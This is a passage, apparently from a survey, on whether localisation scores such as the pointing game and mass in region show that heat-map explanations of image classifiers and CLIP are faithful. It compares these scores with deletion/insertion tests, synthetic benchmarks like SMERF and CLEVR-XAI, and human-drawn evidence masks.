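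For mass in region, a sensible centred map is the average of the method's own maps over many other photographs. This average keeps the method's tendency to highlight certain positions but removes everything specific to the image. On Flickr30k, it also helps to report a separate score for the roughly half of phrases whose boxes do not contain the centre. The uniform map shows how much of the score comes from region size, so researchers should report its score for each group of box sizes as well as overall.

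The wrong phrase should come from the same caption, so that both maps are for the same photograph. Pairs are informative when their boxes are separate, because a correct map can hit both boxes if one is inside the other.

Researchers should score the scrambled model's maps against the boxes as well as measure how much the maps changed. The scores help identify noise maps, which change completely but score no better than a random point before or after scrambling.

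Das, Ghouse and colleagues (2019), in *Semi Supervised Phrase Localization in a Bidirectional Caption-Image Retrieval Framework*, ran a similar control on Flickr30k Entities. Their model, which learned to match photographs with captions, scored 26.4% in the pointing game before training and 51.1% after. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 49.2%, so some of the model's gain may come from learning that the subjects of photographs are usually in the middle.

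## Why agreement with annotations does not show what the model used

An explanation method can do well on all the controls for a localisation score and still be wrong about the model. Good results on the controls show that its heat maps depend on the photograph, the phrase and the model, but they don't show that the model relied on the highlighted regions.

A localisation score shows how well an explanation matches the region the model used only if that region is the annotated one, and the calculation does not check whether it is. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such scores test an explanation against human knowledge that is independent of the model. If two models rely on different parts of a photograph and a method produces the same map for both, the maps get the same score, although at least one of them is wrong.

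### Four combinations of model and map

To keep the argument simple, assume that whatever the model relied on lies either inside the annotated region or outside it. Call a map faithful if its highest point falls on something the model relied on. The pointing game then gives these results:

| What the model relied on | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Something inside the region | Hit | Hit or miss |
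| Something outside the region | Miss | Hit or miss |

An unfaithful map can score a hit even when the model used the object. If a classifier recognised a car by its wheel and the map peaks on the windscreen, the peak is inside the car's box but not on the part the classifier used.

Of the four combinations, a hit rules out only a faithful map of a model that relied on something outside the region, and a miss rules out only a faithful map of a model that relied on something inside it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the extreme case, a method that follows the human annotation and so achieves a perfect IoU whatever the model does.

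In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) suspect that a faithful map scored poorly. They trained a classifier to distinguish types of brain tumour in MRI scans and compared its heat maps with tumour masks. Their main score was mass in region divided by the share of the image that the tumour covers, so a uniform map scores 1. With their own explanation method, the median was 4.20 for meningiomas but 1.73 for gliomas, although both types cover about 4% to 5% of the image.

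Meningiomas have sharp edges, so the evidence for them is mostly inside the mask. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, and the classifier may recognise them partly by the swelling and displacement around them. If so, a faithful map would highlight these signs and score lower because they are outside the mask. This is only a possible explanation, since a poor map would also get a low score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say that annotations are a proxy and that a map can be faithful but badly localised. Yet they chose their method's settings by its localisation scores on training images, which favours settings that highlight the area inside the mask whether or not the classifier relied on the tumour.

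### How a faithful method can come last

Suppose a model recognises a cow in each of 100 photographs, relying on the cow itself in 70 and on the grass in the other 30. Three explanation methods each produce a heat map for "cow" in every photograph. The first always highlights what the model relied on. The second is an object finder that always highlights the cow, regardless of what the model used. The third highlights what the model relied on in half of the photographs in each group, and the cow in the rest.

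| Method | Hits where the model used the cow | Hits where the model used the grass | Score | Maps that point to what the model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful method | 70 | 0 | 70% | 100 |
| Mixed method | 70 | 15 | 85% | 85 |
| Object finder | 70 | 30 | 100% | 70 |

The pointing game ranks the methods in the reverse of the correct order. In 70 photographs, the object finder's maps match what the model used, but only by coincidence.

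This reversal doesn't happen with every set of methods. Let $p$ be the share of images in which the model relies on the object, $q$ the share in which a method follows the model, and $r$ the chance that the method hits the object when it doesn't follow the model. If a method is equally likely to follow the model in both kinds of image, its expected score is

$$\text{score} = qp + (1-q)\,r = r + q\,(p - r)$$

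A more faithful method has a higher $q$, which raises the score only if $p$ is greater than $r$. In the cow example, $p$ is 0.7. A method that follows the model half the time and otherwise points at random scores 0.45 if its random guesses hit the cow 20% of the time. A perfectly faithful method scores 0.70 and correctly ranks higher. But if the unfaithful maps always land on the cow, $r$ is 1 and every gain in faithfulness lowers the score.

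Localisation scores are therefore reasonably good for detecting noisy methods but bad for detecting methods that find objects regardless of the model. Khakzar and colleagues found such methods, which highlight much the same prominent objects for every class.

If researchers knew that the model relied on the cow in 70% of the photographs, they could treat 70% as the target and a higher score as a sign of unfaithful maps. They rarely know this figure for real models and photographs.

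### The father and the child

In the paper that introduced the pointing game, some maps highlight the wrong thing, and Zhang and colleagues interpret these maps in two different ways. In a photograph of a family, their tag classifier's map for "couple" covers the two adults, but its map for "father" mostly covers the child. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a discovery about the classifier, whose concept of a father may depend strongly on the presence of a child.

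In two other photographs, the map for "sink" falls on the faucet and the map for "skis" falls on the ski poles. The paper describes these as "typical failure cases", in the first of which the network "falsely focuses on the faucet".

In all three cases, the map for a word highlights something that usually accompanies the thing the word names. If highlighting the child reflects what the classifier learned, highlighting the faucet may too. The training labels record whether a photograph contains a sink but not where it is. If nearly every training photograph with a faucet also has a sink, the faucet is an excellent sign of a sink and may be easier to recognise than the sink itself. Similarly, a child is probably the best visible evidence that a man is a father.

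The word "failure" makes more sense given what Zhang and colleagues wanted. They write that their ultimate goal goes beyond explaining a classifier's decisions to steering its attention so that it locates objects well. A map for "sink" that points to the faucet fails to locate the sink. The pointing game suited that purpose, but it became a standard test of explanations, where the same map could be a success if the classifier relied on the faucet.

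The maps don't show which interpretation is right. To find out, someone would have to cover the child and the father separately and compare how much each change lowers the score for "father". If covering the child lowers it more, the map is faithful, and it misses the father because the classifier relied more on the child. If covering the child makes no difference, the map is wrong.

*GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents an explanation method for multimodal language models, describes similar cases. In one, the model answers a question correctly, but its explanation map highlights the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people looked at the players. The paper concludes that the model used different but equally informative evidence. That is plausible, since the court often identifies the sport, but the conclusion assumes that the map correctly shows what the model used.

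### What CLIP's heat maps show

Moeller and colleagues use the pointing game both to show that their explanation method is good and to study the weaknesses of CLIP models. Their work is more careful than most, so it is a useful test of how far the pointing game can support each conclusion.

Their method starts from four CLIP scores. If $a$ is the image, $b$ the caption, $r_a$ a black image and $r_b$ an empty caption, then

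$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

is the part of the score that depends on the image and the caption together. It is close to the ordinary score $f(a,b)$ if the black image and the empty caption score about zero. To divide this quantity among pairs of features, the method moves from the empty inputs to the real ones in 50 small steps and averages the gradients along the way. Image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ contribute

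$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i \Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

where $J^a_{ki}$ is the average gradient of the $k$-th number in CLIP's description of the image with respect to feature $i$, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for the text. Adding up the features that belong to one patch and one piece of text gives the contribution of that pair. All the contributions together add up to roughly the full score. This means that the method leaves nothing out, but it doesn't prove that each contribution is in the right place, since a total can be divided in many ways.

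Moeller and colleagues compared their method with four others. Interaction-CAM is a simplified version of their method that takes one step instead of 50. Two others are forms of ITSM, which multiplies CLIP's vectors for each image patch and each piece of text. One form takes the vectors from the output, and the other takes them from an earlier, hidden layer. InteractionLIME fits a simple model to CLIP's scores for partly hidden images and captions.

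They also ran deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore patches in the order the map ranks them and record how CLIP's score for the caption changes. A low deletion result means that the score fell quickly, and a high insertion result means that it recovered quickly. These are the results for OpenAI's model on COCO:

| Method | Highest patch in box | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
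|---|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0% | 16.33 | 24.43 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 21.04 | 20.47 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 38.1% | 20.91 | 20.60 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 20.25 | 20.58 |
| ITSM, output | 21.4% | 23.97 | 16.24 |
| Random order | not given | 20.47 | 20.47 |

All the tests rank the same method best and the same method worst, but they rank the three in between differently. Interaction-CAM is a clear second in the pointing game, but removing patches in the order it gives works slightly worse than removing them at random. The contrast is sharper on another model, which was trained on the public LAION collection and then fine-tuned on COCO. On that model, Interaction-CAM found the box 58.4% of the time, but its deletion result was 91.39, worse than the 85.04 for random order.

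A method can therefore find the annotated object in more than half of the images yet be no better than chance at finding the patches that affect the score. The comparison is imperfect because the deletion test tracks the score for the whole caption, while the pointing game uses the map for one object's name.

#### The same score as a diagnosis

Moeller and colleagues then kept their own method and changed the model. The table gives the percentage of maps with the highest patch inside the box, for models with nearly the same architecture but different training data. "After" means after fine-tuning on captioned photographs from the dataset in question, using the ordinary objective of matching images with captions and no boxes.

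| Training data | COCO, before | COCO, after | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 | 82.9 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| LAION | 63.3 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| CommonPool | 58.8 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| DataComp | 56.0 | 75.1 | 48.9 | 56.0 |
| DFN | 54.3 | 74.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 | 77.1 | 46.4 | 57.2 |

They conclude that CLIP models are worse at linking words to objects in kinds of photographs they haven't trained on, and that a little fine-tuning helps a lot. This is probably at least partly true, but the scores could also be higher because the explanation method works better on the fine-tuned model. Their table of deletion results doesn't separate these possibilities, because it covers the fine-tuned LAION model and the original OpenAI model, not the same model before and after fine-tuning.

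In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained brain tumour classifiers with and without an extra objective that rewards a model if its Grad-CAM map moves with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The objective used no tumour masks, but it raised Grad-CAM's pointing-game accuracy from 27.2% to 36.0% and mass in region from 11.2% to 18.0%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score on a third test, which removes whole regions at a time, stayed at 0.57. The insertion and deletion changes are small compared with the variation between groups of patients, so the safest reading is that the maps moved towards the tumours without becoming clearly more or less faithful.

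The wide differences between object classes, such as sheep and snowboards, may come largely from box size. The change in each class after fine-tuning is better evidence about the model because the boxes stay the same. For the LAION model, horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks improved most. In one example, the fine-tuned model's map highlighted a clock that the original model's map missed completely.

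In another experiment, Moeller and colleagues replaced the name of one object in the caption with that of another, such as one that could plausibly appear in the scene. CLIP's score fell for 95.2% of the COCO pairs, and the contribution from the original object's box fell just as often. On a second set of captions, generated from templates, the score fell for 89.1% of pairs and the contribution for 74.1%. So the contributions usually respond to the word as expected, which supports the method but doesn't show that the box mattered more than its surroundings.

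#### When the map misses

For three of the models, Moeller and colleagues looked at cases in which less than 20% of the positive heat was inside the box. There were about 200 per model, and they sorted them into five groups:

- scenes whose contents usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and sports grounds
- heat that spills over the edge of the box
- objects that are partly hidden or cut off
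- objects that the model confused with something else
- unusual or difficult scenes

Scenes with familiar combinations made up about half of the cases for all three models. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have trouble distinguishing objects that often occur together, perhaps because matching whole captions to whole images does little to teach the difference. They regard heat that extends beyond the box as only a slight disagreement with the annotators.

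None of the five groups covers mistakes by the explanation method, but a miss in a bathroom photograph has the same two possible causes as the map for "sink" that fell on the faucet. CLIP may have relied on the rest of the bathroom, or it may have relied on the sink while the method highlighted something else. Removing the area inside the sink's box from these photographs, and then removing an equally large part of the highlighted surroundings, would help to decide between the two.

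### What each use of the score assumes

Researchers use the pointing game both to rank explanation methods and to compare models. Ranking methods on a fixed model assumes that the model relied on the annotated objects, while comparing models with a fixed method assumes that the method's maps are faithful. The score alone can't support both conclusions, because a low score may mean that the maps are unfaithful or that the model relied on something other than the annotated objects.

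In the work on CLIP, the diagnosis even weakens the ranking. If CLIP often relies on the surroundings in bathrooms and offices, a faithful method should miss the box there, and a rival that hits it should not get credit. The deletion and insertion results give the diagnosis some support because they show, without using boxes, that the method finds patches that matter to CLIP. But these results are averages over many photographs, and the method could still do badly on the few hundred difficult ones.

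If methods are compared on one fixed model, any difference in score comes from the methods. But as the cow example shows, a higher score is evidence of greater faithfulness only if the model usually relied on the annotated object and the methods do not simply highlight objects regardless of what the model used.

Sometimes there is separate evidence for the first condition. If hiding the object makes the model's answer wrong and hiding an equally large area elsewhere does not, the object matters to the answer for that image. A localisation score for such images would mean more than a score for the whole dataset. Researchers can also build tasks in which they know where the evidence is.

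Jin and colleagues take a stricter view. They accept localisation scores for comparing how well models locate objects, with everything else held constant, but reject them for comparing explanation methods. Rejecting them is slightly too strict for images where an independent test has shown that the object matters to the model. But it is the right default for ordinary use of the Flickr30k and COCO annotations, where nobody has run such a test.

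### Agreement as a measure of the model

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses agreement with annotations to find out how models behave, not to grade explanations. It turns each heat map into a region and calculates three measures: the region's IoU with the annotated region, the share of the annotated region it covers, and the share of its own area that lies inside the annotated region. It then sorts images into eight patterns based on these measures and whether the model's answer was correct.

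When the model answers correctly but its map doesn't overlap the object at all, it may have relied on the background, as when the map for an electric locomotive highlights the train tracks. When the answer is wrong, the same lack of overlap can suggest a misleading cue, such as snow that leads the model to answer "arctic fox". A map that lies inside the object's box but covers little of it can mean that part of the object, such as a dog's face, was enough for the model to recognize it.

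In this approach, a low score is worth investigating. Boggust and colleagues call the fidelity of explanation methods an "orthogonal issue", since even a perfect method would produce too many maps for people to inspect. That is true, but the two issues are not independent, because the train tracks are a finding about the model only if the map is faithful. Sorting several thousand images to choose which to look at first requires much weaker assumptions.

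Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average such scores over a dataset to get one number for each model. In one test on models with known shortcuts, they added a small coloured square to images of handwritten digits. One classifier trained on images in which the colour indicated the digit, and another trained on images with random colours. The first was right 99.6% of the time when colours matched digits and 46.1% when they didn't, so it relied on the square. Its gradient maps peaked on the digit in only 4.8% of images and on the square in 93.7%. The second classifier's maps peaked on the digit in 69.9%.

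Here the low score correctly revealed a shortcut, which the drop in accuracy independently confirmed. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, is less clear. Bang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise smiles, using data in which people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair usually weren't. Grad-CAM's highest point never fell on the mouth for this classifier, but it did in 26.3% of images for one trained on balanced data.

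They then trained three more classifiers on balanced data in the same way, all with an accuracy of 92% to 93%:

| Classifier | Highest point on the mouth | Highest point on the nose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% |

Classifier B had almost the same score for the mouth as the biased classifier, although its training data didn't have the bias. Bang and colleagues take this to mean that B uses a different but reasonable part of the face. A low score can therefore indicate that a model doesn't use the expected region, but the score alone can't show whether the model uses a harmful shortcut or a sensible alternative.

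Bang and colleagues also scored 195 models trained on ImageNet. The pointing game and IoU ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the scores depended heavily on the explanation method. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. With plain gradients, transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, scored lower than convolutional networks because their maps tend to highlight whole rectangles. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across architectures. A higher score also did not predict how well a model could be adapted to a different set of images.

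Even the ranking of models can depend on the explanation method. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses three explanation methods to rank six models by mass in region. The models first predict human-named concepts, such as parts of an object, and then use them to choose a class. The average correlation between the three rankings was 0.62 on one dataset but only 0.16 and 0.10 on the other two. Correlations based on six models are unstable, but with correlations this low, a researcher who used a different explanation method could easily have picked a different model as best.

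Agreement is most useful as a measure of the model when the explanation method stays the same, the models have similar architectures, and another kind of test supports the maps. Bang and colleagues met all three conditions in the experiment with the coloured squares.

### Plausibility as a goal in itself

Some researchers defend agreement with people's expectations for its own sake. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that explanations are meant to be useful, that an explanation is useful only if a person understands it, and that plausibility is a prerequisite for understanding. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which is about explanations in general and not heat maps, reports that users never asked to know how the algorithm worked, and suggests that explanations that fit their situation may serve them better. But it warns that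 an explanation can make sense to a user without being faithful to the model or even true.

Jin and colleagues' work with neurosurgeons shows why implausible maps are hard to use. The surgeons preferred maps that left out part of a tumour to maps that highlighted something outside it. A heat map shows only a location, so the reader must supply the rest of the reasoning, for example that the highlighted area is bright after an injection of contrast dye and that this suggests an aggressive tumour. If the map highlights ordinary tissue, the surgeon has no such knowledge to apply.

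Jin and colleagues nevertheless reject plausibility as a goal. They attribute the surgeons' difficulty to the form of the explanation, and think a better one would describe what is important about the highlighted area as well as where it is. Their main objection is that people tend to trust a decision when its explanation seems reasonable. If researchers choose explanation methods for their plausibility, wrong answers will also come with convincing maps. Users will then have no way to spot the errors, and a doctor who accepts every well-explained answer can do no better than the model alone.

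One proposal is to measure whether explanations are more plausible when the model's answers are correct. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. One method's maps hit the annotated region in 90% of images, whether the answer is right or wrong. Another method's maps hit it in 80% of images with right answers and 30% of those with wrong answers, which makes 70% overall. The second method has the lower score but is much more useful to a doctor, because a strange-looking map warns that the answer may be wrong.

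Jin and colleagues don't report an experiment, but their argument is convincing when people use explanations to catch errors. Plausibility is a better goal when researchers already know that several explanations are faithful and want to choose the one that people understand most easily. If a user only wants to know where the tumour is, agreement with the annotation is the right test, but it then evaluates a tool for locating tumours rather than an explanation.

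Researchers still disagree about what localisation scores measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, lists several papers that warn against confusing plausibility with correctness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) treats localisation scores as measures of plausibility. The survey by Wan and colleagues, however, lists the pointing game and IoU under fidelity, its word for faithfulness, rather than under understandability. It also puts the two coverage measures from *Shared Interest* under fidelity, although Boggust and colleagues had explicitly set aside that question.

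### When there is no single used region

Often there may be no single identifiable part of the image that the model relied on, even in principle, although the argument so far has assumed that there is one.

Evidence can be redundant. Suppose a classifier gives "sink" a probability of 0.9 when the sink, the faucet or both are visible, and 0.1 when neither is. If an image shows both, hiding either one alone leaves the probability unchanged, so a test that hides one object at a time would suggest that neither matters. A test that starts with an empty image and reveals one object at a time would suggest that each is enough. A map that highlights only the faucet correctly identifies it as sufficient, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the sink is irrelevant.

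The evidence for a class also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The man in the family photograph may be why the classifier scores "father" above "dog", while the child may be why it scores "father" above "man". For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' contrastive maps, which subtract whatever supports the opposite of a class, will tend to highlight different places from their basic maps. Both maps can be faithful because they explain different things about the classifier's output.

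Transformers also mix information from different parts of an image, because each layer updates the numbers for every patch using the numbers for other patches. Moeller and colleagues calculate contributions at the second-to-last layer because going back to the pixels would take far more computation. At that layer, the numbers for a patch of grass may contain information about the cow beside it, and vice versa. They acknowledge that these numbers are not strictly tied to the part of the image at the same position. A bright patch on the cow therefore shows where the model held useful information late in its calculation, and some of that information may have come from the grass.

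The more of the model's evidence lies outside the annotated region, the lower a faithful map's localisation score. If 60% of the support for "cow" comes from the cow and 40% from the field, a faithful map has a mass in region of 0.60. A map with all its heat on the cow scores 1, although it leaves out 40% of the evidence.

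## Tests that do not depend on object annotations

To judge whether a heat map is faithful, researchers need evidence about the model that comes from neither the heat map nor the object annotations. They can train a model on a task it can solve only by using certain objects, or alter an image and record how the output changes. Some researchers still use human annotations, but ask people to mark the evidence for an answer rather than the object a word names.

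### Training a model to rely on chosen objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained classifiers to rely on evidence chosen in advance. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64 × 64-pixel images with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box 10 pixels wide and a small box 4 pixels wide. Any of the three can be missing, which gives 12 combinations.

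The researchers label each image by a rule, such as "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0". Under this rule, the letter and the small box carry no information about the label, so a classifier that is right for all 12 combinations must respond to the large box. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on new images. For each of their seven rules, it was at least 90% on every combination the rule covers, and usually close to 100%.

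Under the two simple rules, the answer depends on one object, either the large box or the letter. The five complex rules involve several objects. One of them works like this:

- If the large box is present, the answer is 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is missing, the answer is 1 for the letter B and 0 for A.

In an image with the large box and a B but no small box, the answer is 0 whatever the letter is. A faithful map should therefore highlight the large box and not the B.

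Kim and colleagues tested ten explanation methods, some in several versions. Their main score was mass in region, and a method succeeded on a combination if more than half of its heat lay on the objects that determine the answer. Under the simple rules, all methods except plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and the related Deconvnet passed this mark on average. Scores fell as more irrelevant objects appeared, although the rule stayed the same. Only a version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference image, succeeded on every combination tested under both simple rules.

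Under the complex rules, the best methods (Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT) barely reached an average of one half, and the others scored lower. For the image with the large box and the B, most methods highlighted the letter more than the box. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under nearly every rule, so a person could not have told from its maps which rule the classifier had learned.

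The researchers then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method now scored far below one half on its worst combination, even under the simple rules. The objects cover only a few per cent of the image, so a little stray heat across the stadium lowers the score a lot.

Low resolution may have caused some of the failures. The main network for the complex rules had four layers that each halve the image's width and height, while the one for the simple rules had three. If the researchers made the Grad-CAM maps at the last of these layers, as is usual, each cell was about 16 pixels wide, four times the width of the small box. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM's score dropped more than most, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the other methods also did worse under complex rules, and so did all the methods on two standard networks.

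The rules also don't fully settle what a correct map is. They fix which objects determine the answer, but not how the network computes it. A network might register the B and then override it when it detects the large box. The answer in this example also depends on the small box being absent, and a heat map has no obvious way to show an absence.

White boxes on a black background have little in common with photographs, but Kim and colleagues argue that their scores are roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on how well a method would do in more complicated settings. Failures are therefore worth taking seriously, since a method that can't separate two boxes from a letter is unlikely to separate a sink from a faucet. The bound isn't strict, because a coarse method may do better on large objects. Success in SMERF is also weak evidence that a method will work on photographs, as the stadium backgrounds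 showed.

### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses more realistic images. A graphics program produced 10,000 scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface, with shadows and partly hidden objects. The model answers questions about the scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because programs generated both the images and the questions, the researchers have an exact mask for each object and know which objects each question refers to.

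The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve comparisons, positions or counting. The network correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones. The table gives average scores for seven of the methods on questions the network answered correctly. Rank accuracy is the share of a map's highest-scoring pixels that lie in the mask. For complex questions, the mask covers the objects that the question singles out. The researchers left out counting questions.

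| Method | Mass in region, simple | Rank accuracy, simple | Mass in region, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

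These results conflict with the scrambling tests of Adebayo and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM did well and Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Here, Guided Backprop did more than highlight every object. It put 72% of its heat on objects of any kind and 58% on the one in the question, so about four fifths of the heat on objects was on the right one. Grad-CAM's low score is at least partly due to resolution, since its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target was large.

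Arras and colleagues also suggest why maps for different classes often look alike. An ordinary classifier processes the image the same way whichever class a researcher asks about, and only its last layer separates the classes. In their network, the question affects the processing earlier. This could explain why Excitation Backprop did well here, although Khakzar and colleagues found that its maps for different classes were almost identical.

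Unlike the networks in SMERF, this one was not forced to rely on the object in the question, so it might recognise a shape from its shadow, which is outside the mask. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test using just questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object. Mass in region changed by no more than 0.02 for the three leading methods, and the researchers conclude that the network mainly used the objects for other questions too. This reasoning is slightly circular because it depends on the maps under test, but strong reliance on shadows would probably have produced a larger difference.

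The scores also show each method at its best, because the researchers chose its settings on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients needs a reference image, and its mass in region fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when that image was black instead of grey. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its creators recommend. People who explain a model trained on photographs don't have such masks to help them choose settings.

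Arras and colleagues respond to the objection that their scenes are artificial by arguing that the test requires a plain background. In photographs, nobody can rule out that the background helped the model. They admit that the setup is imperfect but consider it more trustworthy than earlier evaluations, partly because it alters neither the model nor the images.

A mosaic of four photographs is a compromise between artificial scenes and ordinary photographs. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, and measure the share of positive heat that falls on the target photographs. Heat on the grass in a cow photograph counts as correct for "cow", so the researchers don't need to know whether the classifier used the cow or the grass. They do have to assume that the evidence for "cow" is only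 in the cow photographs. Fresz and colleagues describe an earlier design that guarantees this by giving each photograph its own output, with no exchange of information between them. However, a mosaic can't test whether a map highlights the right part of a photograph.

### Removing and restoring parts of an image

Deletion and insertion tests work on ordinary photographs and models. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them as an alternative to comparison with human boxes. The deletion test has four steps:

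1. Rank the pixels or patches from most to least important according to the heat map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked ones by replacing them with a constant colour, and record the model's probability for the class.
3. Continue until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A low area is good because it means that the probability fell quickly. Insertion starts with a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the area for either test is

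$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Suppose a photograph has four patches that contain a cow's head, its body, grass and sky. With all four patches hidden, the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.10. Revealing the grass adds 0.50, the head 0.20, the body 0.10 and the sky nothing, for a total of 0.90. One map ranks the patches head, body, grass, sky, and another ranks them grass, head, body, sky.

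| Patches removed | Probability, head first | Probability, grass first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deletion area | 0.475 | 0.30 |

The map that ranks grass first scores better on both the deletion test and the insertion test, with 0.70 against 0.525 on insertion. It would count as a miss in the pointing game because its highest point is not on the cow.

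*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some researchers stop inserting or deleting pixels after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, so areas under the curve from different papers may not be comparable.

### What to put in the gap

A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in most models' training data. If the probability drops, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the unfamiliar hole itself. The probability can also rise artificially when the outline of a restored region happens to look like some other object.

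The choice of filling can also change which map scores better. Suppose the researcher in the cow example blurs patches instead of painting them grey. Blurred grass is still green, so removing it might lower the probability by only 0.10 instead of 0.50. If blurring the head and body has the same effect as greying them, the deletion area is 0.625 for the map that puts the head first and 0.65 for the one that puts grass first. This reverses the ranking, although the classifier and both maps are the same. Neither result is wrong, because greying tests whether the classifier needs the grass at all, while blurring tests whether it needs the fine detail.

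Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to work out what a small blurred area contained, so they used a constant colour for deletion. For insertion they started from a blurred canvas, which avoids the sharp edges that restoring a region to a blank canvas would create. These choices are sensible, but they mean that the two tests differ in what replaces the missing pixels as well as in whether pixels are removed or restored.

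According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharper maps, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because its altered images stay closer to the original, and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) takes the same view. The images do stay closer in the first steps, which influence the score most, but deletion also ends with a blank image. Preferring deletion also benefits the method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence*, which leads on that test, while RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, leads on insertion.

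*Look at the Variance!* reports that a random map got a better insertion score than occlusion, the grey-square method of Zeiler and Fergus, in three of four comparisons on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Occlusion measures how the model's score changes when one part of the photograph is hidden and the rest stays visible, while the early steps of insertion test what the model can recognise from a few fragments.

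Remove and Retrain, which Arras and colleagues describe, is meant to make altered images less unfamiliar to the model. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training image with an average colour and trains a new model on the result. The more accuracy falls compared with removing random pixels, the better the explanation method is judged to be. But the new model may not rely on the same objects as the original. If the original relied on sinks, a new model trained on images without them can learn to rely on faucets and stay just as accurate, and the test would wrongly suggest that the sinks had not mattered.

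Another remedy is to fill the gap realistically, either by blending in neighbouring pixels or by having an image generator paint a replacement. This avoids the grey hole without retraining. But a realistic replacement for a missing patch of grass is usually more grass, which restores the evidence the researcher meant to remove.

It is unclear how much the choice of filling matters in practice. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced pixels with black in steps of 10%, and they report that the trends stayed the same with blur, noise and several other fillings. Their tests covered ten explanation methods and four types of model, so a reversal like the one in the cow example may be uncommon in averages over many images.

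Elisha and colleagues also adapted deletion to questions such as "why a sports car and not a convertible?" They remove the areas that a map marks as favouring one class over the other and track the gap between the two probabilities. This accounts for the fact that the evidence for a class depends on the alternative, which ordinary deletion ignores.

### Asking people for evidence

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) kept human annotation but changed the instructions. For each of 1,100 photographs, ten crowd workers drew around the "salient area(s) that explain the target" object. Adding up the ten drawings gives a graded mask, highest where most workers agreed. For animals, workers often chose the face.

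The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and measured how far each map's values were from the graded mask and from an ordinary object mask. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. They also asked 200 people to rate how well the maps explained the classification. These ratings correlated at 0.43 with the graded-mask scores and 0.27 with the object-mask scores. Graded masks therefore seem to measure plausibility better, at least for cats and dogs, although most of the variation in the ratings remains unexplained.

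Part of that variation came from the raters' habits. They were more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that highlighted the background, and they preferred Grad-CAM's smooth maps to blockier ones more than the mask scores justified.
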